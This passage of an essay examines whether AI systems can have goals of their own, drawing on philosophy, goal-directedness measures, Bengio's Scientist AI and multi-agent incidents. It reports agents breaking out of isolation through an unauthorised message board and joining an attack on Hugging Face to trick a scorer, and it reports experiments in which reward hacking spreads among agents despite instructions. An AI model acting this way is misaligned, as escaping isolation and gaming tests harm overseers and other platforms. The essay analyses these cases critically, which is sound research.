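These examples assume that a designer decides which parts communicate. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

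The agents also divided up the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board passed its work so far to another agent with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the rest. The group thus had a shared memory, a coordinator and the power to act, none of which OpenAI had given it as a group.

It is less clear whether the group also had a common objective. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the inquiry, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Each agent could want that to improve its own score, just as motorists share the locations of speed cameras without forming an organisation. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts to gather information for the others, which looks like acting for the group.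 However, about 500 of the agents that communicated never joined the attack.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or that one could treat the group itself as an agent with worse aims than its members. He notes that a group can have properties that none of its members has, but that this group pursued only the modest goal of getting the answers to its test. He thinks the agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to recruit.

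The evidence is also limited because Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days on OpenAI's premises, and nearly all the data they analysed came from a single week. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report criticises them for using AI to analyse the transcripts and for having no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, which meant they couldn't rerun events with one factor changed.

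The incident's most important limit as evidence about Drexler's model is that all the members were already agents. Each had a task and tools and was persistent enough to keep looking for a way round an obstacle, and OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinator made them readier to defer to one another. The incident shows that agents can combine into something more organised than anyone intended, but it is not evidence that a translator and a route planner would do the same. It still weakens one of Drexler's defences, because clients can't rely on separate services to check one another if the services have a private way to communicate.

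### A habit that spreads

Agents can also affect one another without organising anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

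When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same kind into teams with a shared record, which showed the code teammates submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the change did not depend on teammates. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated.

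But the record had a large effect of its own, and catching the cheats didn't remove it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that the agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, and that the record also shows them a method they might not have found themselves.

He also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, no other agent cheated, so cheating doesn't spread from a planted agent on every task.

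The networks greatly changed their members' behaviour without becoming agents. No coordinator assigned work, no agent gave anything up for the others, and each was still trying to solve its own problem. The cheating spread more like an office habit than a plan. In terms of the four features, the agents had a partly shared memory, since each could see its neighbours' earlier code. They also got feedback from running the visible tests, but they had no shared objective.

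The habit also weakened outside the conversation in which it began. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model he tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents he tested, like those at OpenAI, had tools and a task to complete, so the experiments don't show how simpler services would behave.

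Vaid's experiments do cast doubt on one of Drexler's claims about simpler services. He wrote that fixed functions can't collude, because they can't negotiate or adapt their behaviour to another agent's purpose. Vaid's models were also fixed, in that their parameters didn't change during the experiments, but they adapted because the shared record was part of their input. Any language model that reads other agents' messages before every answer has such a channel, unlike a translator that receives only the text to be translated. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

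## What makes a goal a system's own, and can it be measured?

Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and Vaid's agents cheated even though their instructions forbade it. Whether these systems had begun to form intentions of their own depends on what it takes to have a goal and what makes that goal the system's own. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about both. Some look at whether assuming a goal helps predict what a system does, some at how the system works inside, and some at where the goal came from.

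### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal is a good way to predict its behaviour, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move by tracing signals through the computer's circuits, but would do much better to assume that the program wants to win.

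In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung says a system has the most basic kind of goal-directedness if it aims for a particular state in many different situations and restores that state when something disturbs it. Bacteria meet this standard because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it keeps returning to, and saying that it wants to get the sum right doesn't help us predict what it will do.

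But a thermostat seems to pass too. It brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, so we can predict it quite well by supposing that it wants the room to be warm. If that is enough for having a goal, requiring general intelligence to have goals excludes very little. Dennett accepted this because he saw no sharp line between thermostats and people. Others find it absurd. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane writes that a thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it.

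As with the self-driving car and the twitching robot, the degree to which a system has a goal depends on how much the goal helps predict its behaviour. "It switches on below 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat as well as "it wants the room warm" does, but no rule that short would predict a travel planner that books a coach when the trains are on strike. The planner therefore has a goal to a much greater degree. But the goal came from the traveller, and the prediction would work equally well if the planner had come up with the trip, so it doesn't show whether the goal is the planner's own.

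### What has to happen inside

Ngo finds the intentional stance too loose. It helps with an unfamiliar neural network only if we already have some idea of the network's likely goals, and a clumsy system may pursue a goal so badly that nobody can tell what the goal is. He looks instead at a system's cognition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites his 2020 list of six traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

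A system with all six traits knows that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers long sequences of actions and compares their outcomes, including distant and long-term effects. It works as a whole to carry out the plan it judges best, and changes the plan when circumstances change. Each trait comes in degrees. Satellite navigation has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. A system might know more physics than anyone alive and still have no self-awareness, if its picture of the world left out itself and its answers.

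Ngo also writes about agents having their own goals, but he means something weaker than Jaeger does. He distinguishes between what designers or evolution shaped a system to do well and what the system itself is trying to achieve. An ant helps run a complex colony without aiming to. If a coordinator understood the purpose of a full vaccine fridge and planned how to keep it full, then keeping it full would be its own goal in Ngo's sense, even though the clinic had set that goal.

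Dung's account has five dimensions, and he doesn't add them up into one score, because one system may be more of an agent in some respects and less in others. Besides goal-directedness, he includes autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning and acting for reasons. Applied to two of the clinic's services and a cat, his account might give this profile:

| Dimension | Translator | Vaccine coordinator | Cat |
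|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Little or none | Keeps 200 doses in stock | Seeks food, warmth and much else |
| Autonomy | Waits for a text | Starts itself each morning, but learns little | High |
| Efficacy | Only returns text | Places orders itself | High |
| Planning | None | A day or so ahead | Some |
| Acting for reasons | No | No | Doubtful |

A high score for goal-directedness is hard to get because a system has to work out which action leads to which outcome and how valuable each outcome is, rather than repeat what has worked before. If the depot moves, for example, a courier who works from a map will change her route, but one who turns left at the bakery out of habit will keep doing so.

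Dung's last dimension comes closest to "intention" in the philosophical sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which can typically be set out as a short argument whose major premise gives the goal and whose minor premise gives a way to reach it. The clinic coordinator's reasoning fits this form: the fridge should hold 200 doses, this supplier can deliver them, so order from this supplier. The argument doesn't require whoever acts on it to have chosen the goal.

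Dung proposes a stricter test, on which a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Suppose the coordinator could consider whether 200 doses was a sensible target and tell the clinic if it decided it wasn't. If it endorsed the target after thinking it over, the target would be the coordinator's as well as the clinic's, roughly as a firm's aims can become an employee's.

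Shea requires unity of purpose, which the hungry party guest illustrated. As Shea explains in *Representation and Agency*, the intentional stance already includes this requirement, because nobody can predict a system from its goals if it keeps undermining them. Theories about internal structure have to add the requirement separately, since a system could represent two goals well and still sabotage each while pursuing the other.

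A goal also has to belong to a single lasting system. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that agents built from language models meet this condition. The model keeps no record from one exchange to the next, may give different answers to the same question, and can change course because of a small change in wording. A scaffold can feed its earlier notes back to it, but then the goal lasts only as long as the notes do. If someone edits "find a cheap hotel" in the notes to "find a quiet hotel", the model will pursue the new goal as if it were the original. Perrier and Bennett observe that companies have no single body either, but get a stable identity from institutions such as the law. A collection of services could perhaps get one similarly, from fixed records and procedures.

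### Where the goal came from

Even a system with all these structures might be working entirely for someone else. Aristotle contrasted things whose end lies in their own nature, such as an acorn that grows into an oak, with artefacts such as beds, whose purpose comes from the carpenter. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies this distinction to AI and treats advanced systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design.

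Cochrane makes a similar argument about subgoals. A footballer may try to run past a defender, but this has no point apart from scoring, and scoring has no point apart from the game. He thinks the subgoals an AI invents are likewise meaningless apart from the aims of the people who program and instruct it. Like Jaeger, he connects having goals of one's own to life, because living things have to keep rebuilding their own bodies.

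Shea agrees with the conclusion but doesn't think it depends on biology. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper in *Mind & Language*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but of fundamentally different kinds. AI agents currently act for purposes that someone else imposed, while organisms have purposes of their own. He thinks this remains true when an AI starts to pursue goals that its developers didn't want. But he also thinks AI could come to have its own purposes, and he already sees "tiny hints" of this.

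Shea writes that in nature, purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". One way to understand this is as a loop, in which an animal's behaviour helps to explain why the animal is still there to behave that way. A fox that looks for food finds some, which keeps it alive to go on looking, and foxes that were good at this left more cubs. A travel planner that finds cheap flights also tends to stay in use, but only because customers want cheap flights, so its loop depends on their purposes.

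### Soldiers, sheepdogs and useless keys

A soldier ordered to hold a bridge has his own purposes for obeying, such as protecting his friends and avoiding a court martial. So the requirement that intentions be independent can sensibly apply only to the purposes behind tasks, not to every task. The AI travel planner searches for a hotel because the traveller asked it to, and it follows requests only because it was trained to.

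The soldier didn't choose his deeper purposes, and Jaeger's bacterium didn't choose its drive to survive, so a goal can be a system's own even if it has outside causes. If evolution can give a system its own goals and an engineer can't, the reason may be that evolution has no purposes. An engineer who installs a drive wants something from it, but the soldier's wish to live couldn't be anyone else's goal.

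Sheepdogs are a problem for this answer. Shepherds who wanted their sheep herded spent centuries breeding dogs that liked to herd. The shepherds' purpose explains the dogs' drive as plainly as an engineer's purpose explains a robot's, yet most people would say that a sheepdog herds because it wants to. Shea could reply that the drive is now part of an animal with many purposes of its own, such as eating, resting and staying close to its owner. That is plausible, but it would mean that the drive is the dog's own because of how it fits with the rest of the dog, and that where the drive came from matters much less.

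Goals that nobody intended are even harder to measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to walk through a maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

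Nobody wanted the model to like keys. Perhaps it learned to from stories and games in which keys nearly always open something. If a goal is imposed only when someone else's purpose explains it, the model's goal of getting keys isn't imposed and should count as its own. Dung's account supports the same conclusion, because he treats developing new goals that the designer didn't intend as a sign of high autonomy.

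Shea's opposite verdict is easier to understand if we compare the model to a soldier who receives a garbled order and digs a trench on the wrong hill. The trench serves nobody's purpose, but digging there wasn't his own idea. Similarly, a training process that somebody set up for a purpose may misfire and leave the system with a distorted goal. The agents that tried to trick their test's scorer fit this description well, since developers train agents to score highly.

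The comparison weakens as the distorted goal becomes more firmly established. The soldier would drop his shovel if someone corrected the order. A system that kept its goal after every correction, weighed it against other goals and protected it from change would look much less like someone following a bad order. The model in the maze is far from doing this, and its attraction to keys may be closer to the courier's habit than to a goal.

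### Would it act differently if the world did?

Measurements could at least settle whether a system pursues a goal. Kenton and colleagues propose testing whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, as an agent would. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

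$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7.$$

An experimenter can change where the cheese usually is or how slippery the ice is, then give the mouse time to learn about the change.

| Cheese on the right | Mouse ends up where it meant to | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 70% | Right |
| 10% | 75% | 30% | Left |
| 90% | 25% | 30% | Left |
| 10% | 25% | 70% | Right |

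A mouse that merely likes going right will go right in all four cases. If the mouse instead switches to left for the two middle cases and back to right in the last, it is choosing its direction to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use experiments like this to identify which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

The thermostat alone is not an agent here, though it is one under the intentional stance, because it doesn't adapt. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting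 once training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

This test gives awkward results if we use it to decide whose goal a system is pursuing. If sugar became poisonous, a bacterium that swims towards sugar would probably keep swimming towards it, and only later generations would change. By this test the bacterium is like the thermostat, although Jaeger thinks it acts on its own behalf. Conversely, a language model that reads that the "left" and "right" buttons have changed places can switch buttons at once, so it passes the test even though it is doing exactly what its user asked.

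### A score for a mouse

This test only separates agents from everything else. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on Dennett's idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. They compare two predictions of its behaviour, one that assumes it pursues a certain goal and one that assumes it acts at random. The more accurate the first is compared with the second, the more goal-directed the system is.

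Let $\pi$ be the system's actual behaviour and $U$ a utility function that it might be pursuing. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi'(D\mid I_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

The sum covers every decision $D$, where $I_D$ is the information available at the time and $n_D$ is the number of options. Each $\pi'$ models something that pursues $U$ with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure uses the best of these models, so a system that pursues $U$ clumsily can still get some credit.

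Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeker predicts exactly that, and its average log probability is

$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50.$$

Random guessing gives $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because it is just as unlikely to do so by accident.

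If the mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is, its score for cheese is 0, but its score for being on the left is 0.69. The result depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure. Any system that behaves consistently gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own actions, as Shah's twitching robot would. So MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. They avoid the problem by measuring effects on the world instead, but a low score may only mean that they looked for the wrong goal.

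They tested the score on simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. As they made the agents act more randomly, the scores fell towards zero. Scores also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agents still behaved perfectly, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Computing the score requires trying out different behaviours in the same surroundings, so watching a system at work isn't enough. Scoring complicated systems may also take too much computation.

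### Tests on language models

Language models add a further difficulty, because a model may fail at a task from lack of skill or from lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They first test a model on each part of a task, then estimate how well it could do on the whole if it used all its skill. Its goal-directedness is

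$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result its skills allow}-\text{random result}}.$$

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose random choices give a 15-centimetre tower on average, the model measures well enough to average 17, and it actually averages 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then $1.5/2=0.75$. A model that was bad at measuring could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its measuring ability allowed.

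The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured the blocks less carefully when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Encouraging them to try harder helped only a little. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a real property of the model. All eight models are old now, so these results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

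Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from their maze-walking model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The activity contained more of the map and longer plans before the model reasoned in words about its next move than it did afterwards, when it mostly contained the next step. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map.

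This kind of evidence helps when behaviour has more than one explanation. A model that moves away from the goal may have stopped pursuing it or may only be mistaken about where it is, and the map can show which. The evidence also brings the measurements closer to what Ngo and Dung ask for, since they care about how a system chooses its actions. But this model pursued the goal square because the researchers had instructed it to.

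### Pursuing a goal and owning it

None of these methods can identify whose goal a system is pursuing. Everitt and colleagues don't try to, since they define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues in the same research group, describes agency as acting as if trying to steer the world in some direction, without specifying who chose it.

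Suppose a keeper randomly tells a tame mouse to go left or right, and the mouse always obeys. Its goal-directedness score is 0 if the goal only specifies where it ends up, because it goes to each side half the time. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in the goal for systems that take instructions. If the goal is to end up wherever the keeper says, the score rises to 0.69, the same as for the mouse that always goes to the cheese.

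A researcher can at least find out whether a goal depends on the instructions by varying them. A mouse that heads for the cheese whatever the keeper says isn't getting that goal from the keeper. Similarly, if a client cancels a trip and the travel planner keeps booking hotels, something other than the request is sustaining the goal. But it could be a rule the developer added to earn commission from the hotels.

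Suppose two companies train language models and, by coincidence, end up with identical ones that strongly tend to seek keys. Only the first company wanted this. The models will get the same results on every test and every probe of their internals. But if a goal's origin determines whether it is a system's own, the models may still differ in whether the goal is their own, and only the companies' records could show it.

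The two models can also do exactly the same tasks. So if "independent intention" refers to a goal's history, no ability can depend on it. Someone who requires it for general intelligence must then hold that one of two identical systems could be generally intelligent and the other not, which is a strange use of the word "intelligence". If the phrase instead refers to planning, coherence and the ability to revise one's reasons, it may well affect what a system can do, and researchers can test for it. But a system can have all of these while working on a goal someone else gave it, as a good lawyer does.

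Jaeger can avoid the problem of the identical models, because a cell's self-maintenance is a fact about its present, not only its past. If two systems are identical, either both maintain themselves or neither does. His demand can therefore be tested by checking whether a system produces and repairs its own parts, though none of these measures checks that. He would still have to show that a system needs to maintain itself to think well.

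Whose goal it is matters more for responsibility. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose treating AI systems as agents without legal personhood, whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or companies. They list factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose. A court could then find that an AI travel planner had deliberately misled a hotel, and hold the company that runs it responsible, without deciding whether the planner had any purposes of its own. Shea thinks that recognising the difference lets people choose to keep making AI more powerful as a tool while living things remain the only source of purpose.

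## Can open-ended work be done without lasting goals?

Keeping AI as a tool is a real choice only if tools can do the work people want done. The difficult case is open-ended work, such as a long research programme whose questions change as the answers come in.

### A scientist that only predicts

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed the strongest design for a powerful AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Scientist AI" because its job is to understand the world rather than change it.

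The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. It does this by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories.

Suppose a clinic finds that some of its vaccine has spoiled. The world model assigns equal probability to two causes, a faulty fridge and a warm delivery van. The clinic has since changed couriers, so the next batch has a 90 per cent chance of spoiling if the fridge was the cause and a 10 per cent chance if the van was. When asked for the probability that the next batch will spoil, the inference machine returns $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$. It doesn't order a new fridge, and nothing in its training makes it prefer that the fridge be cold.

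Bengio and colleagues think agency has three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). Someone who is fully conscious but completely paralysed has intelligence without affordances. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing one should be enough to prevent that danger. As a precaution, their design both leaves out goal-directedness and limits affordances to reporting probabilities, where each question has only one correct answer.

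One test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess program prefers winning, but a program that estimates the chance of rain doesn't prefer any outcome if its training rewards only accuracy. If its developers penalised it twice as heavily for missing rain as for a false alarm, it would have a slight preference by this test.

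A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains how training could keep goals out of an AI system. It proposes training the system on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. It also proposes labelling most text as something a person said. If a manufacturer wrote that its fridge never fails, the system would treat this as a fact about what the manufacturer wrote, which leaves open whether the claim is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, so it may also pick up their drives.

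Hidden goals might still arise by accident. The 2026 paper proves that, under certain conditions,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and they expect $C$ to be modest because training never rewards those errors. These arguments are plausible, but they don't measure $R$ or $C$, and the result is only as reliable as those two values.

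The Scientist AI is also only a plan so far. The 2026 paper sets out what the labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. So the design shows how general intelligence without goals might work, but not that anyone can build it.

### Choosing an experiment without wanting a result

A scientist has to decide what to test, which looks like the kind of choice that requires a goal. Bengio and colleagues would choose experiments by how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty. If $T$ is the true theory, $o$ is a possible result and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, an experiment's expected information gain is

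$$H(T)-\sum_o P(o)\,H(T\mid o).$$

The clinic starts with one bit of uncertainty, because the fridge and the van are equally likely to be the cause. It could put a thermometer in the fridge, which would show a high temperature 90 per cent of the time if the fridge is the cause and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. Either reading would leave the clinic 90 per cent sure of the cause, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Or it could ask the old courier, who would say the van was cold 90 per cent of the time if it was, and 80 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The expected gain from asking is only about 0.01 bits, so the system recommends the thermometer.

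Real laboratories have far too many possible experiments to score each one. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a generator that proposes more informative experiments more often. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

This method doesn't favour any particular answer. A company that hopes its drug works may choose tests that the drug will probably pass, but such tests have low information gain because everyone can guess the result.

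A system that chooses real experiments for the information they provide still has a preference, and Bengio and colleagues accept that it might tamper with the source of that information. They suggest describing each experiment in a way that rules this out.

Information gain also doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking. Weighing every pebble on a beach would answer many questions about pebbles, few of them worth asking. The clinic in the example had already decided that it cared about spoiled vaccine. Someone might later have to notice that a vaccine that needs no cooling would make the question unnecessary. A predictor could estimate how many illnesses each line of research would prevent, but only after someone had decided that preventing illness was the goal.

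Chai and Railton doubt that inquiry can be separated from agency. They write that "inquiry is a form of agency", and that every action based on an expectation is also an experiment, because the result may prove the expectation wrong. In Bengio's design, the machine makes the predictions, while people act and supply the reasons for acting. This is consistent with Chai and Railton's view if the people who run the experiments count as part of the inquiry.

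### Putting the predictor in a loop

Someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that does three things:

1. It asks the predictor which action is most likely to achieve some goal.
2. It carries out that action.
3. It adds what happened to the next question and starts again.

The predictor doesn't change, but the combined system now has a goal, a memory and the ability to act. If the goal were a week in Portugal, the system could do everything the travel planner does.

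Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their technical answer is a guardrail, in which another copy of the Scientist AI estimates the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which an agent proposes installing a software patch and a non-agentic predictor forecasts the consequences. Bengio and colleagues add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties, because someone could leave the guardrail out.

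This answer may make the loop safer, but the loop is still an agent. The 2026 paper accepts this. It puts any agency the system needs into a scaffold whose goals people can read and check, and claims only that the predictor inside has no goals. The scaffold is also its answer to the worry that a passive system would lose to rivals that run experiments and use tools. The scaffold can search databases and run programs, and the predictor can use the results. But Bengio and colleagues leave designing a full agent of this kind to later work, so they haven't shown that it would be competitive.

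The loop is a serious problem for the Scientist AI as a safety measure, because one careless user is enough to create an agent. But it also supports the view that intelligence doesn't require goals. If a short program can turn the predictor into a capable agent, most of the agent's ability must already have been in the predictor. The loop adds only persistence and a goal typed by the user.

### Why agents need models, but models don't need agents

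*General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) contains a theorem that might seem to tie intelligence to agency. The theorem covers agents that pursue a given goal in a simple environment, with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. An agent counts as general if it does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps. The theorem shows that such an agent must have learned an accurate model of what its actions do, and that anyone can recover this model by watching what the agent chooses.

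Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An experimenter asks it to choose between two goals for its next ten pushes, either that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A good agent picks the likelier goal. The door has a 35 per cent chance of opening at most six times and a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot will choose "more than" when $k$ is six and "at most" when $k$ is seven. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on roughly 70 per cent of pushes, although the robot never stated a probability. Using more pushes makes the estimate more precise. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that only has to succeed at its next step needn't have such a model of its environment.

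So an AI can't become a general agent by learning a large set of reflexes without any understanding of the world. But the theorem doesn't imply that anything with a good world model must be an agent. A good taxi driver has to know the streets, but a street map contains much of the same knowledge and isn't an agent. The theorem also doesn't prove that a machine can learn a rich model of the world without acting in it, as the Scientist AI would have to.

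The theorem also doesn't support the view that general intelligence requires goals of one's own. Its agents get every goal from outside, and they are general because they can pursue almost any goal they are given.

### Two famous problems

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of what AI can achieve with goals it is given. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a computer-checkable version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

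In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger tables, the determinant remains fairly easy to compute because its minus signs allow shortcuts. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, calls this "for now" the year's most important result in his field.

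People had posed both problems long before. Leslie Valiant introduced VP and VNP in 1979, and Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Even if an AI had picked them from a list of open problems, mathematicians had already worked out why they mattered and what would count as a solution.

The proofs therefore show that a system can have deep new ideas while working on a problem someone else chose. The new construction Moshkovitz describes is hard to reconcile with Roli and colleagues' view that no algorithm can produce mathematical insight.

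But the proofs don't show that AI can choose problems as well as it solves them. Khot noticed that one unproved statement, if true, would settle many other questions, and he received the Nevanlinna Prize in 2014 largely for posing it and exploring its consequences. A client could ask an AI for conjectures of that quality, so this work could be a service too. The results would be hard to judge, though, because a proof checker can verify a proof in hours, whereas mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a conjecture was worth posing.

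### Games without instructions

The mathematicians' goals were unusually precise. ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday life, using unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, learn how the game works, infer what counts as winning and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

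GPT-6 Astra did far better, but its score depended on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own. The standard scaffold carries forward the notes a model selects. OpenAI's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps reasoning |
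|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

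Astra had the same goal under both scaffolds, but the amount of its earlier work it could use changed. The improvement therefore comes from lasting state, not from a more lasting goal. However, OpenAI's scaffold changed more than one thing. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Better handling of the history probably accounts for much of that rise.

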